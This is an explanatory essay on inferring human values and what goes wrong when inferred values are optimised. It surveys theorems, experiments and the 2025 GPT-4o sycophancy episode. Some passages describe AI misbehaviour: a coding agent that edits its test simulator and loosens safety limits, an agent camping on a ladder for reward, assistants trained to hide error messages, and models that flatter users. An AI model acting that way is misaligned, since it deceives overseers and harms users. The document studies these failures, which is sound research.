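A better human model improves a learner's predictions, but even perfect predictions may not be enough to work out what people want. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked on the 2017 experiments with video clips, describes a problem in which we have a table of everything a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited power. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem, because real learners have neither the table nor the computer, and he thinks it is still wide open.

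For the listener who is embarrassed by a song, the table would include how often she plays it with friends watching, how often she plays it alone, and what she would tell her sister about it. The answer seems to be somewhere in the table, but because the entries aren't labelled, someone still has to decide which show her taste and which show her embarrassment.

### Prediction gives imitation

A system that can predict an expert's next action can take that action itself, so a perfect predictor is enough to build a machine that performs as well as the expert. Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to get roughly this far. He is more concerned about tasks where people want a machine to do better than any available expert. A perfect model of a town planner reproduces her mistakes along with her skill, so to improve on her, a system would also have to identify which of her decisions were mistakes.

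Suppose someone keeps building narrow roads. They may underestimate traffic, or they may want to discourage driving. Both explanations predict more narrow roads. A system that acts on the first explanation will widen the roads, while one that acts on the second may narrow them further. Training usually rewards accurate predictions, which here give no reason to prefer either explanation.

Christiano doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals is any easier than describing their behaviour completely. A principled answer to what the human brain optimises would most likely be reproductive success, which isn't what anyone building an assistant is looking for. In a narrow task such as driving across town, people act almost rationally, and a simple model of random error is good enough. He doesn't expect such a model to work for designing a city or running a company.

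One suggestion is to model people as rational within the limits of their computing power. If someone is offered a prize for naming the millionth digit of π and gets it wrong, a learner that assumes she always chooses the best action will infer that she didn't want the prize, while one that allows for limited computing power will infer that the calculation was too hard. This works for mistakes that come from difficult calculations, but it does little to explain the listener's choice of song, which needed no calculation. The learner also needs initial assumptions about which goals and mental limits are likely, and the table doesn't provide them.

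Prediction and value learning also have different purposes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict it. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts this with treating people as having preferences so that we can satisfy them. The description of a person that best predicts their behaviour may be no use for satisfying their preferences.

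### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this worry into a theorem. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy:

p(R) = π

The planner p contains all of the person's rationality, biases and blind spots. A human model is therefore an assumption about p. Mindermann and Armstrong suppose that the learner already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so watching the person for longer can't teach it anything more. They call a planner and a reward function compatible with the person if together they produce π.

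A comment on an informal account of the result by Armstrong provides an example with a single choice. Someone picks up a kitchen knife. She could make a sandwich or stab herself, and she makes a sandwich. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for the sandwich | Reward for the stabbing |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | −1 |
| Indifferent: makes a sandwich whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
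| Perverse: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 1 |

In the last pair, she wants to stab herself and reliably does the opposite of what she wants. This is absurd, but nothing she does later can refute it. If a planner and a reward function explain everything she does, then the opposite reward function, paired with a planner that treats every reward as its opposite, explains it equally well.

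Beyond these three pairs, the theorem shows that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner ignores the rewards and produces that behaviour. This ambiguity is worse than the ones researchers already knew about. Uncertainty about the scale of the rewards, for example, does no harm, because it doesn't affect the ranking of the options. Other ambiguities disappear if the learner can watch a rational person in enough different environments, but more environments may not help if the person's rationality is unknown.

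A cautious system might try to choose a policy that does tolerably well whatever the person wants. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this fails too. Suppose all rewards lie in a fixed range, and let R be the reward function for which the best and worst policies differ most. Call this difference D. If a policy's loss is how far it falls short of the best policy, D is the largest possible loss. Under R, any policy the system follows loses some part of D. Under −R, the best and worst policies swap places, so the same policy loses the rest of D. One of these losses must be at least D/2. The person's behaviour rules out neither R nor −R, so the system can't guarantee a loss smaller than half the largest possible loss.

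Learners sometimes infer planners and rewards together in experiments. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, discuss one in which simulated people walked around a grid of vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops. Some planned badly, and some didn't know which places were open. The learner inferred their preferences fairly well, but it considered only six planners, none of them perverse. Even then, it sometimes couldn't settle on one explanation, concluding for example that a person was either very erratic or naive about future temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann don't fault the experiment for restricting the planners, because their theorem implies that any such experiment has to assume something.

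### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Many theories usually fit the same data, and scientists tend to prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a theory's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour is a million lines long. Any compatible pair of planner and reward function must also reproduce that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. The indifferent pair needs only a few more lines, because its planner runs the program and its reward function is always zero. In another pair, the planner always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to the action the program predicts and 0 to all others. According to this pair, she is perfectly rational at every moment and has no goal except to do exactly what she does.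 Both pairs are among the simplest that fit her behaviour, but they are useless to an assistant.

We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposite. In the kitchen example, "take the highest" is as long as "take the lowest", and reversing the signs in a list of rewards doesn't make the list longer. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the two versions will have similar complexity in any programming language where it is easy to insert a minus sign.

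The argument is less certain for the other claim, that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the useless ones, which the paper presents as a conjecture. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's rationality would have to include the size of that difference. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person may change her mind after hearing an argument. The policy alone doesn't determine which of these views is right, so a reasonable pair seems to need extra information.

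This conjecture is open to doubt. If a person's behaviour comes from her goals and her way of pursuing them, the shortest program that reproduces it may compute both. The million lines would then already contain the reasonable pair, and the useless pairs would be slightly longer because they are built on top of it. The true pair is complicated, but that doesn't show that there is a simpler way to produce the same behaviour. However, this reply works only if the brain contains one part that works like a reward function and another that works like a planner, and a product of evolution may not be so tidy. The reply also doesn't address the reversed signs.

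### How people manage it

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Inferring what people want is therefore still possible, but someone has to supply the assumptions, because collecting more data on behaviour can't replace them.

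Armstrong and Mindermann describe a spelling bee contestant asked to spell "normative". He says "N, O, A", swears, calls himself an idiot, goes red and looks at his feet. Anyone watching would conclude that he had wanted to get it right. To a learner without assumptions, the blush is just another output of his policy. A developer could add the assumption that signs of shame indicate that someone has failed to get what they wanted. A preference for simple explanations then becomes useful, because it is simpler to assume that shame means much the same thing each time than to give every blush a new meaning.

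Such assumptions can go wrong. A system that learned to treat shame as bad in itself might try to prevent people from feeling it, whatever they had done. People who only pretend to be embarrassed would also mislead a learner, so the developer would need another assumption about when embarrassment is sincere.

Nobody knows how many assumptions would be enough. The commenter who gave the kitchen knife example argued that a few obvious ones would be, because watching someone make a single sandwich is enough to reject the indifferent and perverse explanations. Armstrong agreed that any particular wrong explanation is easy to reject, but thought that an enormous number would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He thought a developer who excluded them all would effectively have written the answer by hand. The commenter replied that harmful explanations would at least be a smaller share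 of those left. Both points are reasonable, and the disagreement is hard to settle until someone writes the assumptions down precisely enough to test.

Another proposal was to require a simple reward function and a planner that is good at maximising it. Its author noticed that this tends to pick out intermediate goals that serve many purposes. Someone who earns and saves effectively would seem to want money for its own sake, the same mistake Armstrong's imaginary AI made when it asked someone what they wanted.

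Developers may also add assumptions without noticing. In a talk about the result, Armstrong describes a programmer whose clickbait filter removes an article that the programmer doesn't consider clickbait. The programmer calls this a bug and fixes it, but the code contained no objective error. The programmer was relying on their own values to judge the article. This works fairly well because people's values are similar, but users who disagreed with the programmer would still get the programmer's judgement.

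### Looking inside the agent

The theorem is about behaviour, so a learner that can also see how a person reaches decisions has more evidence. That evidence would matter most for desires that never show in behaviour. A man might want to leave his religious community but also want his family's approval. If some filter in his mind blocked every action and word that would serve the first desire, Christiano's table would contain no trace of the desire to leave, even in his answers to direct questions.

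People who boast about wants they never act on may be pretending to have them. That explanation is less plausible for this man, because he doesn't mention his desire to leave. It is harder to explain how anyone inspecting his brain could tell that desire from a mere thought about leaving.

Armstrong works through this problem with Alice, whose poker hand could be an attempt either to win money or to lose to Bob. He writes her decision as a short program:

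estimate = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂

She calls if the estimate is above 0.5 and folds otherwise. h₁ measures how often her cards, combined with those on the table, would beat a random hand. h₂ depends on how Bob behaves, and the number a sets how much weight each gets.

Suppose Alice's four tens make h₁ = 0.99, and Bob's confidence makes h₂ = 0.2. With a = 0.9, the estimate is 0.911, so she calls. If her program instead has her call only when the estimate is below 0.5, and a = 0.1, the estimate is 0.279 and she calls again. Someone who saw only the call couldn't tell these programs apart, but a reader of the programs would say that the first Alice trusts her cards and is trying to win, while the second trusts Bob's confidence and is trying to lose.

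This reading depends on our assumption that h₂ estimates Alice's chances, but we can tell from the program only that h₂ responds to Bob's behaviour. If Alice thinks Bob is a habitual bluffer, his confidence would make her expect him to have a weak hand. A program that folds when he looks confident would then be folding in order to lose.

Armstrong suggests two findings, either of which would make it much more natural to call the number an estimate of Alice's chances. The number might change with experience, so that after Bob turns out to have a good hand, it is lower the next time he behaves the same way. Or it might rise when her own cards improve.

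He uses the word game Codenames to show how a bad estimate can look like a hidden goal. Bob says "aquatic" to point Alice towards the word "dolphin", but she picks "New York". Her program picks the word closest to Bob's clue in its map of his associations, but that map is poor and even gets worse with experience. On this evidence, she might be trying to lose. But if the map belongs to a larger model of Bob, which she uses whenever she thinks about him, it is more likely that she is trying to understand him and failing.

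Even knowing an agent's complete program may not be enough to identify its goal. In another of Armstrong's examples, all an agent does is keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then keep pressing a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. The agent may want to press the first button, and the switch forces it to act against its wishes. It may want to press the second, and the switch frees it from a tiresome social duty. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys. Armstrong makes the same point in his talk with a diagram of an agent whose knowledge and preferences both feed into its actions. If someone erased the labels, an observer could put them back the wrong way round.

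Armstrong therefore adds an assumption about where to find preferences. In the discussion below *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he says people build partial mental models of situations and label some outcomes in them as better than others. He would treat these labels as the raw material of a person's preferences. Two people who behave identically could have different labels, so the theorem would no longer apply.

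A commenter pointed out that this doesn't remove all the ambiguity. When Ann thinks about what Bob wants, her brain contains a labelled model of Bob, and the system has to distinguish that model's labels from her own. The commenter also expected most neuroscientists to say that their data and models won't be good enough for this within ten years. Armstrong conceded that reading preferences from brains in this way is closer to science fiction for now. Even so, the commenter called it the most promising approach to value learning they knew of.

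### Language models as models of people

Large language models are the closest available substitute for Christiano's table, which nobody has. They can predict what people will do in almost any situation someone can describe, and researchers use them to simulate participants in studies. How useful they are for value learning depends partly on the assumptions about people that their predictions reflect.

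Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked five models from 2024 to predict people's choices between gambles. One such choice might be between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. They used 9,831 problems from an existing dataset, each answered by at least 15 people. They compared the models' predictions with people's choices and with a simple rule of rational choice, which is to take the gamble with the highest average payoff.

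When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they predicted that people would follow the rule much more closely than they did. The predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule, while people's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's choices, so they captured some of the ways people depart from the rule, but not nearly enough to predict their choices accurately. The results were similar when the researchers asked for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble. When they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational and closer to what the human participants chose.

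Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' answers matched the rule less closely but did not predict people any better. GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model, sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, which is closer to value learning. In 47 observations from an earlier psychology experiment, the models saw which set of objects someone had chosen and had to infer what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human participants. Psychologists have found that people also assume others are more rational than they are, so the model and the participants could be making the same mistake. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the model understood how people choose.

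A system that perfectly learned people's normative assumptions would also learn their tendency to overestimate how rational people are, which complicates the proposal to learn these assumptions from people. The system might treat an impulsive purchase as a sign of what someone values, and a human checking its conclusion would probably agree. That agreement would show that people share assumptions, but those assumptions could still be wrong.

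Companies have replaced all five of these models, and newer ones may behave differently. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of language models experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers, but in tasks about beliefs, the advanced large models often gave rational ones. The models were giving their own answers, not predicting people's, so the results don't directly test whether Liu and colleagues' result still holds. They do suggest a risk in using such models as simulated participants, because a model that gets the question about Linda the bank teller right doesn't represent the majority of people, who get it wrong.

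Simulated participants may also reproduce people's dishonesty. In 2024, Salecha and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. When a prompt contained enough questions for the models to identify it as a personality test, their answers shifted towards traits that people admire, such as being outgoing and calm. A researcher using such models to find out what people privately want could get the same respectable answers that make ordinary surveys unreliable.

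Training on records of what people did can improve prediction. Liu and colleagues note that a language model other researchers had fine-tuned on the gambling data predicted those choices about as well as models built for the purpose. Centaur, which Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, extends this approach to 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants. It predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than existing psychological models did, and it could also predict choices in some experiments unlike those it had trained on. Critics have questioned whether it works the way a mind does, since it can perform far beyond human ability on tests of short-term memory.

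Christiano's problem would remain even with a more accurate model. Suppose the model correctly predicts that 70 per cent of people will take $5 for certain over an even chance of $12, which is worth $6 on average. A developer building a savings assistant needs to know whether these people care about safety or are making a mistake they would like help to avoid, and the prediction is the same either way. The assistant should keep their money in a bank account if they care about safety, but it might suggest shares if they are making a mistake.

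## What happens when wrongly inferred values are optimised?

A reward model can be almost perfectly accurate and still lead a system to make a very bad choice. Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 answers to a user's question. It correctly gives 999 of them scores between 0 and 1, but it gives the last one a 2 when its true value is −5. Its average error is only 0.007, so it would pass almost any test of accuracy. But a system that searches all 1,000 answers for the highest score will always pick the bad one.

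Searching for the highest score tends to select an option whose score is too high, even when the errors are pure noise. If 1,000 answers are equally good and each score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, the errors average out to zero, but the top score will be about 3.2 too high. With only ten answers, it would be about 1.5 too high. This is harmless when all the answers are equally good, but if the biggest overestimates belong to bad answers, a more thorough search is more likely to find them.

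Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that low error on the training data does not guarantee good behaviour. The data cover what people or earlier versions of the system did, but optimisation can move the system towards actions that are rare or absent in the data. If labellers never saw an answer like the one worth −5, their comparisons would not have corrected its score.

### Leaving out something people value

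When people hide a want or don't know they have it, the inferred reward function may leave it out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines a robot that optimises an objective covering only some of the things a person cares about. Because resources are limited, the robot eventually has to take from one thing to get more of another.

In one of their examples, the designer of a recommender cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The recommender's objective counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose those two start at 1 each, the other two start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below zero:

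| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Recommender's score | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The recommender's score rises throughout, but utility rises only until midway and ends below where it started. An early trial would have made the objective look good.

The loss here is modest because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if something the objective omits can fall far enough, prolonged optimisation will push utility below any given level. The proof assumes that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. This assumption is plausible where each further gain is worth less or requires giving up more. It fails if one unit of well-being can always be traded for exactly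 one unit of revenue, because the trade then never lowers the total. The theorem also doesn't establish how soon the decline begins.

In this model, the system takes resources away from whatever its objective omits. Someone who conceals a want is therefore worse off than if the system ignored that want.

### Treating means as ends

A reward function can also include things people want only as a means to something else, like the boring task that a learner may think someone does for pleasure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, found that even slightly confusing means with ends can lead a system to behave as badly as possible.

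Comparisons of short clips can lead to this mistake. In *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Van Roy (2025) imagines a robot in a grid with treasure in one corner. If neither of two clips reaches the treasure, the usual formula predicts that a labeller will have no preference. But people will probably choose the clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure, and the reward model will then treat getting closer as valuable in itself.

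Marklund and colleagues show how much damage this can do with a three-state example, which could describe a training course. A woman waits for a place on the course, with a 1 per cent chance of getting one each day. The course takes one unpleasant day, worth −1 to her. The next day she does something worth 100, then goes back to waiting. A full cycle takes 102 days on average and has a total value of 99, or about 0.97 a day.

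Suppose an assistant has learned a reward function that is correct except that it gives the course day a value of 5. Under that function, finishing the course brings 105 every 102 days, or about 1.03 a day, while repeating the course forever brings 5 a day. The assistant therefore keeps her on the course, and she actually gets −1 a day, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues call such an error slight. A value of 5 is only a twentieth of the largest reward, but it makes something she dislikes look like something she enjoys. They prove that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends produces the worst result if the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. A smaller degree of confusion may therefore need a more extreme environment to produce that result. They expect the problem to arise where the real goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy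 to repeat, but they have proved it only for this example.

Marklund and colleagues also consider labellers who are honest, know exactly what they want, and compare single steps while correctly taking into account what each step will lead to. Even with unlimited comparisons, the usual method misreads their answers, because it learns how promising each state is and treats that as its reward. With a 1 per cent chance of a place each day, this leads to the worst result whenever the final reward is above about 1.01.

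In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play video games using reward functions learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting the reward that the learned function gave for being close to the key.

### Does better search make things worse?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by the same three researchers, makes a broader argument about agents that optimise a fixed objective based only on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages rare and passing simulated safety tests. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, and it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent could hardly do this, because it would struggle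 to get any software change accepted.

They prove a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences the objective must contain to be safe:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is a capable agent's average chance, across the environments it might face, of bringing about the one outcome that is most achievable overall. D measures how far the safe level of performance is above what the agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. If the safe level is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is best, and an arbitrary goal gives about 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the objective needs 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes.

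A developer could supply that much information. Marklund and colleagues think far more would be needed in practice, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem assumes that knowing how much people like one outcome reveals nothing about how much they like any other. People who object to one blackout will object to most others, so a system can learn a lot from a few examples. The researchers extend the proof to groups of equally valued outcomes and argue that the requirement would remain enormous, but they still assume that the value of one group reveals nothing about the value of another. The result supports the claim that a powerful optimiser can find gaps in an objective more strongly than the claim that every learned objective would end in catastrophe.

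They also prove that, however little information the designer can convey, some objective will leave people better off than they were at the start if the agent optimises it only gently. This fits the recommender example, in which utility rose before it fell.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophancy as exploiting evaluators' quirks to make answers look better without improving them.

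OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It acknowledges that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers.

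A change in the weight given to user ratings could suddenly alter which answer training favours. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 40 per cent of the total, the candid answer scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.72. At 50 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

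OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. The results of its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial could not have served as an independent check on the training, because both relied on whether users liked the answers.

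The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong from early usage and from users' feedback, which had also helped to cause the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

This is the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. The episode is good evidence that optimising for approval can produce flattery, but not that the thumbs data would have done so without the other changes.

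### What flattery does to users

The problem extended beyond one update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. If people endorsed 40 actions in 100, the models would endorse about 60.

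The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. A single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The 2025 preprint gives detailed results for the experiment in which people chatted with a model live. Flattery changed their average ratings as follows:

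| Rating | Change in points (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.06 (0.12) |
| Likelihood of repairing the relationship | −0.51 (0.14) |
| Quality of the model's responses | +0.38 (0.09) |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.51 (0.13) |
| Moral trust in the model | +0.31 (0.10) |

Some of these people may have been in the right and had no need to apologise. But nothing suggests that those who got the flattering model had behaved better than the others, so flattery must have made some of them too sure of themselves. The experiment measured what people intended to do, and they may have acted differently later.

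People gave higher ratings to the model that made them less willing to reconcile. A developer who fitted a reward function to those ratings would get one that rewards flattery and predicts future ratings well.

The article appeared in March 2026, and companies have released new models since the tests were run, so these figures do not show how the newest chatbots behave. After the 2025 episode, OpenAI said that it would test for sycophancy before each launch and that a bad result could stop a release. Such a test should catch flattery as obvious as GPT-4o's. Whether it would catch a model that agrees with people only somewhat too often is less clear, especially since The Decoder reports that even the least sycophantic model in the study endorsed users far more often than people did.

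### When raters see only part of what happened

Someone who rates advice about a quarrel sees the advice but not whether the friendship recovers. In *When Your AI Deceives You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what RLHF learns from people in this position. They assume that labellers choose by the Boltzmann formula, based on what the labellers believe happened. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then learns how good the system's behaviour looks to labellers, which can differ from how good it is.

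One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 6. A failure is worth −4 if the error is visible and −5 if it is hidden, because the user then doesn't know what to fix. When labellers see an empty log, they think it equally likely that the assistant did nothing, which is worth 0, or that it hid a failure, so they value the log at −2.5. They therefore prefer an empty log to a visible error.

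If the assistant shows its errors, its average value is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, and labellers value it correctly. If it hides them, its real average falls to 0.5, but its apparent average rises to 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.75. RLHF will train it to hide errors, even though the labellers know it might be doing so. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another if labellers overestimate its value more and it appears at least as good. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

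The assistant may also waste effort on looking good to labellers. Suppose it can install a program quietly, which is worth 6 to the user, or install it and print a long log proving that the installation worked, which is worth only 5 because the user has to scroll through the log. If labellers who see no log think there is an even chance that nothing happened, they value the quiet installation at 3. RLHF will then train the assistant to print the log, and the user will get 1 less each time than from the quiet installation. This is overjustification, in which a policy performs worse so that labellers underestimate it less.

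Lang and colleagues prove that if labellers' limited view leads RLHF to a policy that is worse than the best one, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided that the same events always look the same to labellers. The reasoning is short. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Suppose RLHF picks a policy that is really worse than the best one but appears at least as good. The last two terms must then make up the difference, so either overestimation has gone up or underestimation has gone down.

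The proof assumes that labellers choose sensibly given their beliefs, so Lang and colleagues expect real problems to be at least as bad. They also mention an early experiment in which evaluators misinterpreted the movement of a simulated robot hand.

### How the system changes its own data

A system that optimises wrongly inferred values can change what people want and who is still there to rate it. Developers then train the next version on ratings affected by those changes.

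Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot, and 60 prefer agreeable answers while 40 prefer candid ones. The Bradley-Terry formula gives agreeable answers a lead of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The developer trains the chatbot to be more agreeable, and half of those who prefer candid answers stop using it. In the next round, 60 of the remaining 80 prefer agreeable answers, and the lead grows to ln(60/20), or about 1.1. The data make agreeable answers look much more popular than before, although nobody has changed their mind.

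If ten of the 20 remaining users who wanted candour also get used to praise and come to prefer it, the lead rises to ln(70/10), or about 1.95. The developer can't tell from the ratings how much of the increase came from users leaving and how much from users changing their preferences. Either way, the new reward function predicts the remaining users' ratings accurately, so it would appear to have improved if its predictions were tested.

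There is evidence for parts of this loop. The recommender that kept adjusting people's feeds after a moderation campaign ended was learning from behaviour that the platform itself had caused. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made people surer that they were right and more willing to come back, so those who liked it might also supply more of the later ratings. But the experiments measured the effects of a single conversation, so they don't show that months of flattery change what people want from a chatbot, and some users may tire of it.

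OpenAI said in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with users who enjoy flattery at first and later resent it, but users who have come to depend on flattery will still report being satisfied.

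## Which remedy fits which error?

A remedy for one kind of misleading goal may do nothing for another. Paying for honest answers might have helped with the dinner guest who praised a stew he disliked, but it would not have helped with the woman who moved to another city for a larger salary, because she already believed what she said.

### Inferring biases and goals together

One remedy is to infer a person's systematic mistakes along with her goals, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). Their learner uses Bayes' rule to assign a probability to every combination of five unknowns: what the person wants, what she believes, whether she foresees her own temptations, how steeply she discounts the future, and how random her choices are.

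Their test was the grid of cafés and doughnut shops that Armstrong and Mindermann later discussed. In one scene, a woman sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain her route. Suppose doughnuts are worth 6 to her when she arrives and −5 one step later, when she regrets them. The café is worth 5 to her one step after she arrives. She divides each value by 1 plus the number of steps until she receives it. At the start, the nearest doughnut shop is three steps away and the café is six, so doughnuts are worth 6/4 − 5/5 = 0.5 and the café 5/8, or about 0.63. She heads for the café. When she is one step from the second doughnut shop and three from the café, doughnuts are worth 6/2 − 5/3, or about 1.33, and the café only 5/5 = 1. A learner that allows for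 hyperbolic discounting can infer that she values the café more, but not enough to walk past the doughnuts.

In another test, someone chose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking a longer route to avoid a doughnut shop. The learner assigned a 59 per cent probability to this person preferring the café. A learner without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

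Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with people's judgements. Of 50 people who saw the same three choices, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to show much. The results were clearer in a separate experiment, where 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information and had gone to the café before. They rated temptation as the best explanation of the detours. But other participants, who didn't know what the walker knew, favoured explanations such as the walker not having heard of the nearer doughnut shop.

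Agreement with human judges is a weak standard because people tend to overestimate how rational others are. Evans and colleagues themselves say that finding a better standard is a priority.

### Learning the bias from data

A learner of this kind can consider only the biases that its designers thought of. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that allows for impatience, but not for underestimation, might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and might then delete her draft so that she can write it again.

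They tried to learn the bias instead. A neural network took a map and a reward function and predicted the route a person would choose. Once the network had learned how someone planned, the learner could work backwards from her routes to her rewards. Because any reward function can explain any behaviour, they had to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The learner also needed either some tasks where it already knew what the person wanted, or the assumption that her planning was close to optimal.

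The tests used 12 kinds of simulated walker on small grids. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation and some misjudged risks, and half of the 12 also acted with Boltzmann noise. The score is the reward that a system would collect by planning with the inferred values, as a share of the most it could collect:

| Method | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Assume that the walker is optimal | 67.0 |
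| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 |
| Learn the bias from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 |
| Learn the bias, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4 |
| Learn the bias from an arbitrary starting point | 2.6 |

The method in the last row predicted behaviour best, even though the values it inferred were almost worthless. On new grids, it correctly predicted 72 per cent of an optimal walker's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the method that started from an optimal planner.

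Learning the bias also introduced errors, because neural networks plan only approximately. With optimal walkers, replacing the network with an exact calculation raised the score from about 87 per cent to 98 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, and recommend combining data with what psychologists know about people. Their full results support learning more than this conclusion suggests. The exact calculation scored below 9 per cent with two of the noisy walkers and averaged 72 per cent over all 12, worse than either of the successful learning methods.

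None of these walkers was a real person. A developer could use a game with cash prizes, where the rewards are known, but people may plan differently in a game than in their careers. They also have little to hide in a game, so the learner would find out nothing about how they hide things elsewhere.

Adding concealment to the list of biases helps only if the learner also observes the person when they believe they have no reason to conceal anything. Suppose a learner allows for the embarrassment of the woman whose music app showed friends what she played. Her public choices fit any song value and embarrassment penalty, as long as the value minus the penalty is −0.85. If the learner also observes that she plays the song 73 per cent of the time when she believes she is alone, it can infer that the song's value is 1 and the embarrassment penalty is 1.85.

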